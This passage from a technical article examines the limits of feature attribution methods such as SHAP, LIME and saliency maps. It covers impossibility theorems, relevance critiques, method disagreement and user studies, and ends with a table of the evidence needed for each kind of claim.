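| Rises until income is 0.4, then stays level | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rises to 1 at an income of 0.25, then falls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Falls until income is 0.4, then rises | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

Income has the same attribution under the first three functions, but raising income to 0.6 helps the applicant under the first, changes nothing under the second and hurts the applicant under the third. This increase has the same effect under the first and last functions, but income's attributions under them have opposite signs.

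The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the reference gives some weight to values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, as the reference income of 0 does here. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Networks of max(0, s) units satisfy the second assumption at moderate sizes.

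Now take any two behaviours, such as "the score rises with income near 0.5" and "the score falls", and any rule that chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip has 0.5 for each and reaches the same total, so no rule of this kind has a better guarantee than guessing.

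This result concerns the worst case. A rule could be right for nearly every model that lenders train and still have no guarantee, because the class also contains models for which it is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x with a random normal a, they state that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, if the average of xⁿ over the references lies between 1/2 and 1. That condition is not quite enough, because the rate also depends heavily on which references are used. With n = 2 and the references −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree 31% of the time, but with 0.8 as the only reference they disagree 2% of the time.

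They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. One task was to predict whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would give a higher average output than lowering it. They predicted "higher" whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

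The rule accounts for some of SHAP's poor result. In the earlier example without the cap, an applicant with below-average savings had a SHAP value of −0.1 for savings, although more savings would have raised the score. In a linear model, dividing the SHAP value by the feature's value minus its average gives the correct weight. The experiment did not include this step, so it tested a common way of reading the chart rather than the best possible one. By the theorem, however, no correction works for every network.

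### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not rule out other sources of information. The gradient reliably shows how the model's output responds to a small enough change in the input, and for larger changes the analyst can run the model on the changed inputs.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether the score stays flat for every increase in income up to 0.05 or moves by at least 0.01 somewhere in that range. If the score never changes faster than income does, five runs at steps of 0.01 are enough to tell. If the score does move by 0.01 at some point, that point is less than 0.01 away from one of the runs, which is too close for the score to return to its original value, so at least one run must show a change.

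Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random queries. The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting that the model responds to those pixels. That is about a tenth of the runs in the earlier Kernel SHAP example with 30 features. The guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, which analysts seldom know for a trained network.

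Liu and colleagues studied which patients cancer trials exclude, and concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changes survival. But *Null importance* (2026) points out that a zero Shapley value does not imply zero contribution, because positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel. Dropping each criterion in turn and recomputing the hazard ratio would directly measure the effect of removing that criterion alone.

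### Features that cannot change the decision

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) began a line of criticism of another natural reading of a long bar, which is that the decision depended on that feature. The critics use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

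*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a classifier with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. It is like an alarm that sounds when exactly one of three doors is open, unless x1 switches it off.

For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is on, all the doors are closed and the output is 0. The closed doors are sufficient for this output because they keep the alarm silent whether it is on or off, so the switch x1 is irrelevant. Each door is relevant because opening it alone would set off the alarm. With all 16 inputs equally likely, the SHAP values are 0.172 for the switch and −0.120 for each door, so the irrelevant switch has the longest bar in a plot of these values.

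A relevant feature can also get nothing. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. At (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output. The average output is 3/4 with no inputs known, 1 with x1 known and 5/4 with x2 known, so

φ1 = ½ · (1 − 3/4) + ½ · (1 − 5/4) = 0

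φ2 = ½ · (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 1/4

The whole attribution goes to the input that cannot affect the output while x1 is 1. Similar examples have been reported for continuous models, so the problem does not come from yes-or-no inputs.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. But this happens in only 10% of all function-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in only 0.16%.

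*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also examines published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases for a medical tree and in 82 of 486 for a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. These counts treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, but some combinations are more common than others among real patients.

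### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. In the alarm example, learning that the alarm is on raises the chance of a sound from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive value of x1 reflects this. The value is also consistent with Shapley's dummy axiom, because x1 changes the output for other inputs. The value is correct, but it does not mean that x1 was needed for the silence.

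Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and doubt that any meaning of the values could keep them from misleading people. However, one of their own examples suggests such a meaning. The medical decision tree diagnosed a patient with the disease, and either of two pairs of facts was sufficient for the diagnosis. SHAP gave −0.143 to the absence of small bleeding spots on the skin, which was irrelevant, and only 0.045 to each of two relevant facts. A doctor might well want to know that the missing spots counted against the diagnosis, even though they could not change it. The criticism does hold against anyone who reads the ranking as a list of what the decision depended on, as many users do.

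Christoph Molnar's essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends explanation methods more generally, arguing that misleading examples are no reason to abandon a method whose benefits outweigh its harms. Molnar notes that SHAP values reproduce the expected curves for linear and additive models, but concedes that the balance of benefit and harm across all real uses is hard to measure. His defence is reasonable when attributions are used to explore a model, but weaker when they explain a refusal that the applicant may challenge, because even one wrong explanation does harm.

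### Corrected scores

The critics do not reject Shapley's rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025) locates the fault in the value function, and Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For the silent alarm, a coalition has value 1 only if it contains all three doors, so each door gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In general, a feature's corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The definition also works for classes with no numerical order.

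The correction has drawbacks. For the loan applicant at (0.2, 0.2), neither input alone guarantees the score of 0.6, so each gets 1/2, although income contributed twice as much as savings. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the outcome. For a numerical output, the user has to decide how large a change still counts as the same prediction.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that respects relevance can be computed quickly in general. The program nuSHAP avoids this difficulty for complex models by checking sufficiency only against a sample of rows. "Guaranteed" then means that no row in the sample contradicts the claim, which is weaker than a proof.

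### Alerts in a 5G network

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which finds minimal sets of feature values that are sufficient for an alert. They used both methods to explain alerts from boosted decision trees trained to detect attacks in three datasets from 5G mobile networks, with up to 478 features.

VoTE-XAI selected fewer features than SHAP and was more consistent across alerts of the same attack type. It selected every feature that SHAP ranked at the top, so on these data SHAP's top features were a sensible place for a security engineer to start. Dismissing features with short bars calls for more caution, because the two methods differed considerably in the features they selected overall.

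Minimal sets are shorter than SHAP explanations partly because they leave features out by definition, while SHAP gives every feature a number. Consistency is useful for planning a response. But the study measured only brevity, consistency and speed, so it doesn't show which explanation identified the cause of an attack more accurately.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) also found frequent disagreement outside security. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, they compared six attribution methods on four datasets of tables, text and images. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and stricter versions also require the same order or sign. When they showed conflicting explanations to data scientists, many resolved the conflict with ad hoc rules, such as choosing the explanation that matched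 their intuition.

Squared errors rank the stuck thermometer first and SHAP with the average row ranks it last, so the two explanations do not overlap at k = 1. Familiarity is a poor reason to choose one method over the other, because they measure different things about the alarm.

SHAP and its corrected version also rank features differently. Létoffé and colleagues compared their top five features on 11 datasets, using a score that is near 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overlap. The average score ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower dataset to 0 on a dataset of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated. That is too strong for the iris dataset, although some overlap is unavoidable there because it has only four features.

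Agreement between attribution methods is reassuring only if the methods could have disagreed. Galinkin cites a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation on average when they use the same noise, so their agreement adds little evidence. If two methods conflict, the analyst should write down what each one measures, discard any that does not address the user's question, and test the remaining claim on the model. For the loan applicant, running the model once with income set to 0 is more useful than counting how many of five charts agree.

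### What people do with attributions

A user needs to know what the numbers in an attribution mean to interpret it correctly. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists as they looked for common problems in data and models, and then surveyed 197 others. The participants used either SHAP charts or a tool that displays additive models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants build models for a living, so a loan officer or a nurse is unlikely to do better without training.

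Galinkin reviews related experiments in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation works, and so are expert interviews without a control group, such as those about the warranty claims.

A better test gives people a task with a measurable result. Galinkin describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident while keeping the meaning clear to human readers. Explanations from LIME and integrated gradients did not improve their results. Participants who saw the coefficients of a linear model trained to imitate the language model were significantly better at changing the language model's answers. Those coefficients describe the language model's general behavior, which may be more useful than a local explanation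 for predicting its response to new wording.

Finding a fault that the user does not suspect is even harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective for this, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

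This is consistent with the successes on planted signals described earlier, because a tester who inserted a code word can check its rank, while an ordinary user sees many bright areas on a map and has to guess which of them is a fault. An unremarkable map is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts. If a map looks suspicious, the developer can test the suspected cue by removing it from some images, adding it to others and measuring how the predictions change.

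### Maps on medical images

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods, applied to several networks, with radiologists at locating signs of disease. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Maps tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident.

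A map with a poor score may still represent the network accurately, because the network may have used something other than the diseased area. Either way, a doctor should not treat the bright region as an outline of the disease, and should be most careful with small findings.

Even a well-placed map does not show what in the highlighted region the model used, a point Galinkin cites from Ghassemi and colleagues. A bright patch on a lung could reflect a tumour, the texture of the tissue or a tube left by earlier treatment. Editing the tube out of the image and running the network again would test whether the tube affected the prediction.

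### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists claims that people commonly base on attributions, with the further evidence that each one requires.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the attribution |
|---|---|
| "Income accounts for most of the gap between this score and the average" | The reference population, the sampling error and a repeat with a second background sample |
| "A slightly higher income would raise this score" | The gradient at this input, or a run with a slightly higher income |
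| "With an income of 0.4, this applicant would be approved" | A run with exactly that change, and a check that the changed row is realistic |
| "The model ignores this feature" | Runs that vary the feature over its whole range for many different inputs, or a proof from the model's structure |
| "These features were enough to decide the case" | A proof of sufficiency, or a search for counterexamples with the sample reported |
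| "The network relies on the watermark" | Predictions for the same images with the watermark added and removed |
| "The bright region shows the disease" | Accuracy against specialists' outlines for findings of similar size and shape |
| "Sensor 1 is broken" | A measurement with another instrument |
| "Raising people's savings would make them more likely to repay" | An experiment, or a causal analysis with its assumptions stated |
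| "The explanation helps staff make better decisions" | A controlled comparison with staff who see the prediction alone, scored on correct decisions |
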